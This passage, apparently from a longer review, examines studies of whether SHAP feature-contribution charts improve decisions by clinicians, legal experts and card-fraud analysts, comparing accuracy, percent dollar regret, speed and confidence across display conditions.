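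Another clinician had expected central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, to drive the recommendation. Because it was missing from the chart, the clinician had to spend "a little bit more mental energy" working out where the advice came from. Here too, a measurement could be important for choosing a treatment without being among the features that best distinguish the patient's state from the others.

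Legal experts raised a similar difficulty with a consumer credit model. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) collected questionnaires from nine experts and conducted six follow-up interviews. The experts acted as a bank's legal adviser and assessed explanations of refused loans under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions.

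Two experts thought the SHAP charts for individual customers might be cognitively misleading, and others found them confusing or only somewhat useful. One also suspected that a chart of the features' overall importance was misleading, because moving money from a savings account to a checking account should not improve a customer's chance of getting a loan.

The objection depends on reading the chart as advice about what to change, and a chart of average importance can't be used that way. The expert may still have noticed a real weakness, which the bank could check by rerunning the model with the same total divided differently between the accounts. If the score improved, customers could manipulate it without becoming any safer to lend to. Otherwise, the problem would be that the chart is easy to misread.

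Some experts thought that the individual charts, though hard to understand, could help a customer decide what to ask the bank about, and that the customer could contest the decision without fully understanding the explanation. But the experts generally thought the charts were inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair. In the interviews, two experts stressed that customers need a justification for the decision as well as an account of how the model reached it.

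Each expert assessed explanations for two customers, one whom the model had correctly rated as high-risk and one whom it had rated wrongly. Their answers did not appear to differ between the two. The experts were judging the explanations rather than looking for the model's mistakes, so this does not show that they would miss a wrong refusal. The researchers also acknowledge that most participants were academics and that some questions were leading.

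### Comparing responses to a surprise

Some professionals in these studies reacted to the recommendation or alert as a whole rather than to individual feature contributions, so the examples below are only a guide to how they might respond to a surprising bar on a SHAP chart.

| Response | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Check the record | A clinician looked at the patient's data again and noticed that she had received no fluids | Whether the reader missed something or an entry is wrong |
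| Supply context | Security analysts asked about the network and earlier alerts, and screeners weighed protective factors | Whether facts outside the model change the case |
| Dismiss the model | A clinician rejected advice after failing to connect a blood test with the treatment | Little, unless the chart explains the step in question |
| Ignore the chart | Seven clinicians kept to their own assessment throughout | Nothing about the model, though the decision may still be right |

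The time available affects which response is practical. Intensive-care clinicians can start a treatment and reassess the patient an hour later. Child welfare screeners discuss a case for a few minutes, then either send it for investigation or close it. A security analyst may be able to look up a computer's history quickly, but has many other alerts waiting.

Eight of the clinicians expected the model to follow the sepsis guidelines, which recommend fluids before vasopressors. One began to lose trust in it when it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure did not seem low. Guidelines summarise a lot of evidence, so it is reasonable to doubt a recommendation that departs from them. But a clinician who rejects every such recommendation will miss any better treatment the model has found for some patients.

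Expertise was most clearly useful when clinicians questioned the doses. The model recommended 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours for one patient, which a clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". The dose was probably so small because the researchers had divided doses into levels containing similar numbers of records. Most four-hour periods involved little fluid, so even the higher levels were low by clinical standards. Someone without experience of intensive care might have accepted the figure. The clinician had good reason to distrust the dose, but the faulty dose did not show that giving the patient more fluid was wrong.

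## Whether SHAP explanations improve decisions

A professional's sound objection to one recommendation does not show that professionals decide better with SHAP than without it. To test that, researchers need cases with known outcomes and three conditions, in which reviewers see the data alone, the data with the model's score, or the data with the score and the SHAP contributions. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of the score, but only comparing the second and third shows what SHAP adds.

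### Anaesthesiologists who never saw the score alone

*Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that predicts when a patient under general anaesthesia will run dangerously low on oxygen. It learned from minute-by-minute records of more than 50,000 operations, and its display shows what is raising or lowering the risk. According to the University of Washington, the anaesthesiologists who advised the project said they were not satisfied with just a prediction.

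Five anaesthesiologists judged the risk from recordings of past operations, and did better with the system than without it. But with the system, they always saw the prediction and the SHAP explanation together. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) points out that this comparison can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. The whole improvement may have come from the prediction, and the explanation might even have reduced it.

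The gap matters because SHAP has become the dominant way to explain prediction models in anaesthesiology, according to Wang, Song and Wang (*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, 2026). They add that hospitals have largely not adopted these models at the bedside.

### Three fraud analysts and a balanced sample

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) included all three conditions. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed card payments to an online retailer, using the software they knew from work. The researchers took the payments from the range of scores where the retailer's model was uncertain, and chose them so that half were fraudulent. The SHAP display listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it.

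| Information shown | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

Half the payments were fraudulent, so an accuracy of 51% is about what random guessing would achieve. The drop in accuracy when the score appeared was significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.10 (p = 0.08). Adding SHAP seemed to recover most of the loss, but that gain was not significant. The paper's abstract says that all the explanation methods improved accuracy over the score alone, without mentioning that the gain from SHAP was not significant.

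The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. A rough calculation from the published percentages puts the 95% interval for SHAP's effect at about zero to a gain of 18 percentage points. The true interval may be wider, because the calculation treats the payments as independent even though only three people reviewed them.

The gain is harder to interpret because all three analysts began with data alone, then saw the score, and saw the explanations last, so they had more practice by the time SHAP appeared. Even if SHAP did help, it only brought their accuracy back to roughly what it was before they saw the model's score. The full display more clearly improved speed, as analysts took about 14 seconds less per payment than with data alone.

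### Percent dollar regret

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment in a more realistic set-up, with the same three analysts each reviewing different payments. Each condition had 500 payments, and 15% were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue. Analysts could approve a payment, decline it or, as in their normal work, escalate it to a senior colleague. The researchers published a shorter version of the paper at the AAAI conference in 2024.

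Accuracy is a poor measure in such a queue. Someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. The researchers therefore measured *percent dollar regret*, the revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer as a share of what it would earn if every decision were right:

$$\text{PDR}=\frac{(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,V_{\text{blocked}}+\alpha\,V_{\text{missed}}}{(1+\lambda)\,V_{\text{honest}}}$$

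Here $V_{\text{blocked}}$ is the total value of honest payments that analysts declined, $V_{\text{missed}}$ is the total value of frauds they approved, and $V_{\text{honest}}$ is the total value of all honest payments. The researchers assumed a customer's future business is worth three times the current payment ($\lambda=3$). They also assumed declining an honest payment has a 50% chance of losing the sale ($\beta=0.5$) and a 10% chance of losing the customer ($\delta=0.1$). A missed fraud costs three times its value ($\alpha=3$), partly because it may attract more fraud.

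A legitimate $100 payment is therefore worth $400 to the retailer, and declining it costs $80 on average. Approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs $300.

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100 each, of which 15 are frauds. The possible revenue is 85 × $400 = $34,000. If the analyst misses 8 frauds and declines 10 honest payments, the retailer loses $2,400 + $800 = $3,200, a regret of 9.4% of possible revenue. Approving every payment would lose $4,500, or 13.2%, even though it would be more accurate (85% against the analyst's 82%).

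The researchers based these values on purchase records and conversations with the analysts after the experiment. They also tried a range of other plausible values, and none produced a significant difference in regret between any conditions.

### Slower decisions and no clear saving

| Information shown | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments blocked | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
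| Data | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

Adding SHAP to the score had no significant effect on regret, accuracy, frauds caught or legitimate payments blocked, but it slowed the analysts by 16 seconds per payment (p = 0.01).

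These figures also show how a study like the one with anaesthesiologists can mislead. If the researchers had compared only the data alone with the full display, they would have found that a system with SHAP raised accuracy by 5.3 points, without learning that the score by itself raised it by 5.6.

About 6 of the 16 extra seconds with SHAP came from more frequent escalations, not from reading the chart. The researchers assumed that a senior colleague needs ten minutes for an escalated payment and added this to the decision time. Analysts escalated 3.2% of payments with SHAP and 2.2% without it. This difference was not significant, so a more reliable estimate of the time SHAP adds is probably nearer to 10 seconds.

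The regret result is less precise than the two averages suggest. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User Studies* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reanalyses the data and reports 90% intervals of 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP and 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone. SHAP could plausibly have raised or lowered regret by two percentage points without the experiment detecting it, and a retailer would care about a change of that size.

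### Charts of random and irrelevant features

In two further conditions, Amarasinghe and colleagues showed the analysts charts that were useless by design. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed details unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the payment time or the last two digits of the card number. These charts should have helped as much as SHAP if the mere presence of a chart made people think harder, but less if its content mattered.

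Neither chart significantly changed regret, and the results with random features were slightly better than those with SHAP. One would expect this if the analysts mostly ignored the charts.

They did notice that something was wrong. They rated the quality of the information lower than when they had seen only the data, although the same data and score were still on the screen. They were also less confident than with the real explanations. But they did not escalate more payments, and their decisions were not measurably worse.

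The interviews afterwards suggest why. One analyst stopped using explanations that made no sense and so reviewed the payments faster. Another read each explanation carefully and checked it against the data. The third found that the charts could point to parts of the data worth a closer look, but took the charts into account only if they regularly matched experience.

The researchers conclude that real explanations made analysts more confident without improving their decisions. The increase in confidence is clearer for LIME and TreeInterpreter, another method for explaining tree-based models, than for SHAP. Analysts chose the highest confidence rating for 24% of payments with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 36% with LIME and 33% with TreeInterpreter. The researchers do not list the increase with SHAP as significant. SHAP did improve the analysts' opinion of their information, which they rated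 as good for 64% of payments, up from 54% with the score alone.

The conditions again came in a fixed order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the random and irrelevant features last. By then the analysts may have learned to skip the chart, which could be why they took longer with SHAP than with random features. Practice may also explain part of the time saved when the score first appeared. But it doesn't readily explain why the analysts slowed down when SHAP replaced the score-only display, unless they needed time to get used to a new part of the screen.

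### Why the two fraud studies disagree

Neither study found that SHAP significantly improved decisions once analysts had the model's score. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest a larger disagreement between the two studies. They say that the first study attributed a significant increase in accuracy to the explanations, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran it, describe the improvement over the score alone as not significant.

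The score lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by almost 6 in the second.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the balanced sample misled the analysts. People who normally see about 15 frauds in every 100 payments may approve too many payments in a sample where half are fraudulent. In the first study, the analysts missed between 64% and 75% of the frauds, depending on the condition.

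The share of frauds also affects accuracy directly, even if the analysts behave in the same way. Applying the error rates from the first study to a queue with 15% frauds gives these figures:

| Information shown | First study, half frauds | First study, adjusted to 15% frauds | Second study, 15% frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 62% | 77% | 77% |
| Data and score | 51% | 72% | 82% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 79% | 82% |

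The adjustment removes the difference for data alone and nearly all of it for SHAP. It does not explain why the score made decisions worse in the first study and better in the second. This reversal may be due to chance, since the first study had only 200 payments in each of those two conditions. The analysts may also have benefited from experience, having already worked with the score and the charts in the first study. The option to escalate may also have let them avoid deciding some of the hardest payments.

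### Eight versions of SHAP

Three analysts from one retailer can't represent everyone who reviews alerts. In the larger study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, 37 participants each reviewed cases with and without explanations, in random rather than fixed order. They did not know which of eight versions of SHAP had produced each chart. The versions differ in how they fill in absent features.

The table shows odds ratios relative to no explanation, where 1 means no difference. For confidence, an odds ratio above 1 means participants tended to choose a higher rating on a scale of weak, moderate and strong.

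| Version | What replaces an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Values from the background data | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | Background values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | Values that are likely given the present features | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| Uniform | Any value within a set range, all equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| Mean baseline | The average value | 1.05 | 1.49 |
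| Zero baseline | Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Counterfactual | Values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 |

No version of SHAP reliably changed accuracy. For someone who is right 70% of the time without an explanation, estimated accuracy with one ranges from about 64% (marginal) to 74% (joint-marginal). Each estimate is uncertain. For joint-marginal SHAP, the most promising version, a rough 95% interval is about 65% to 80%.

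The audit did not find the general slowdown that the three fraud analysts had experienced. The estimated increase in review time for a typical case ranged from 0% to 16%, and was 1% for marginal SHAP, the most common version. Participants became considerably faster as they reviewed more cases, which supports the concern about practice in the two fraud studies. The professional analysts were no more accurate than the other participants, but this comparison is weak because there were only five of them.

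### Confidence without accuracy

According to the audit's abstract, explanations "consistently increased decision confidence". All eight odds ratios are above 1, but the paper's discussion lists only three versions (conditional, counterfactual and mean baseline) that raised confidence substantially. If 40% of decisions would have a strong rating without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to about 51%.

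The evidence for the other five is weaker. Filtered conditional SHAP has a p-value of about 0.03, by a rough calculation from the standard errors, which is not convincing after eight tests. For the remaining four, including marginal SHAP, the data are compatible with no change. All eight estimates point the same way, but they share one comparison group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent comparisons. If participants happened to feel unusually unsure in the cases without explanations, all eight estimates would rise together.

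Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see the combination of higher confidence and unchanged accuracy as a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The risk is plausible, but these two results don't show that people followed the model more often when it was wrong. In this invented example, the model is right about 140 of 200 cases:

| Display | Reviewer right when the model is right | Reviewer right when the model is wrong | Overall accuracy |
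|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 126 of 140 | 18 of 60 | 72% |
| Score and explanation, more over-reliance | 134 of 140 | 10 of 60 | 72% |
| Score and explanation, less over-reliance | 118 of 140 | 26 of 60 | 72% |

Confidence could rise with either explanation. To detect over-reliance, researchers need to check whether explanations make people less accurate on the cases the model gets wrong. The audit found that participants were much less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth, but this result combines all the conditions, and the audit doesn't report whether explanations made the problem worse.

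Extra confidence could also do harm by making reviewers check less. The second fraud study showed no sign of this, since analysts escalated slightly more payments when they had the SHAP chart.

### Recent studies that found benefits

Some recent work is more favourable to explanations, though it mostly concerns other systems and tasks. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, both to make decisions and to create things. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation, though crowdworkers tended to benefit less than others. The advantage was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

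That result can't settle the question about SHAP. The review left out simple predictive models, so its results don't cover systems like the retailer's fraud model. It also compares people who had an AI with people who had none, which is the same problem as in the study of anaesthesiologists. Experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in many other ways, and the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the results, with only small checks by the researchers.

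The same review found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. An earlier meta-analysis by the same team, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found a similar pattern. The fraud analysts did not fit this pattern. On the payments they reviewed with SHAP, their regret was 9.7%, compared with the 10.9% that Martin and colleagues calculated for the model alone. On the payments they reviewed with only the score, their regret was 9.2%, compared with 13.3% for the model alone.

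*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes a fairer comparison, between people who saw an explanation and people who did not, by reanalysing earlier experiments in which people worked with an AI on text. When the task was to spot deceptive writing, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved accuracy. The paper also estimates that fully using the information in the text could have improved accuracy by roughly 10% to 15% over what people achieved with the prediction alone, so there was room for explanations to help.

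For SHAP on tabular data, the most encouraging of the newer results is still the non-significant gain in Cau and Spano's loan experiment.

### Could helpful and harmful adjustments cancel out?

An average effect near zero does not mean that SHAP changed nothing. Some reviewers might use a strange contribution to find an error in the record, while others reject a correct score because they misread a negative bar. Let $q$ be a reviewer's accuracy without SHAP, $a$ the share of wrong answers that SHAP corrects, and $b$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

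$$\Delta=(1-q)\,a-q\,b$$

Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time without SHAP explanations. If seeing them leads the reviewer to correct 20% of the wrong answers, accuracy rises by 4 points. If the reviewer also changes 5% of the right answers to wrong ones, this cancels the gain, even though 8% of the decisions have changed. A good reviewer is hard to help because most of their answers are already right. At 80% accuracy, the share of wrong answers corrected must be four times the share of right answers made wrong to break even.

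None of the trials with fraud analysts tested this hypothesis. It is consistent with the first student experiment and Chen and colleagues' study, since the estimated changes of answer in both included corrections and new mistakes.

In the second fraud study, with about 75 frauds and 425 honest payments in each condition, the published rates imply that analysts caught about 8 fewer frauds with SHAP than with the score alone, but wrongly blocked about 6 fewer honest payments. These changes largely offset each other, so accuracy hardly changed. The analysts made almost the same shift when the chart listed random features, so the content of the SHAP chart is unlikely to be the cause. Practice, or some other change in how the analysts worked through the later stages, is at least as likely.

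A simpler possibility is that the charts contained little useful information. Martin and colleagues trained new models to detect fraud from the information the analysts had seen, including the score and the explanation. These simulated reviewers had a regret of 8.1% with SHAP and 9.7% without an explanation, but the difference was not significant. Each condition had only 500 test payments, so the 90% intervals were wide (5.2% to 10.5% with SHAP and 4.7% to 12.7% without), and the charts may still have contained useful information. The simulation is also weak evidence about how people reason, because it predicted individual analysts' decisions no better than the fraud model's score did.

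In the same simulation, Martin and colleagues removed all the payment data except the score and the six contributions, and regret rose from 8.1% to 9.7%, a small change given the uncertainty. If people could also manage with this shorter display, SHAP might save time by replacing most of the screen instead of adding to it. The analysts had asked for something similar, with all the important points in one window. But a shorter display would also hide the facts they need to question the model, and the researchers say that finding out whether it works would take a study with real users.

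To test whether helpful and harmful adjustments cancel out, researchers could record each analyst's answer with the score alone, then show the SHAP chart and record any change. A second group would reconsider their answers without the chart, to separate the effect of SHAP from the effect of thinking again. The researchers could then compare how often each group corrected a wrong answer or abandoned a right one, counting cases where the score was right separately from those where it was wrong.

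Such a trial should also last long enough for analysts to learn. In their real work, they regularly receive feedback on their performance and on particular mistakes, but they received none in the experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues. Feedback is uncommon in other studies too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) lists only ten that provided it during the main task. Analysts who regularly found out which of their objections had been right might make more helpful adjustments and fewer harmful ones.
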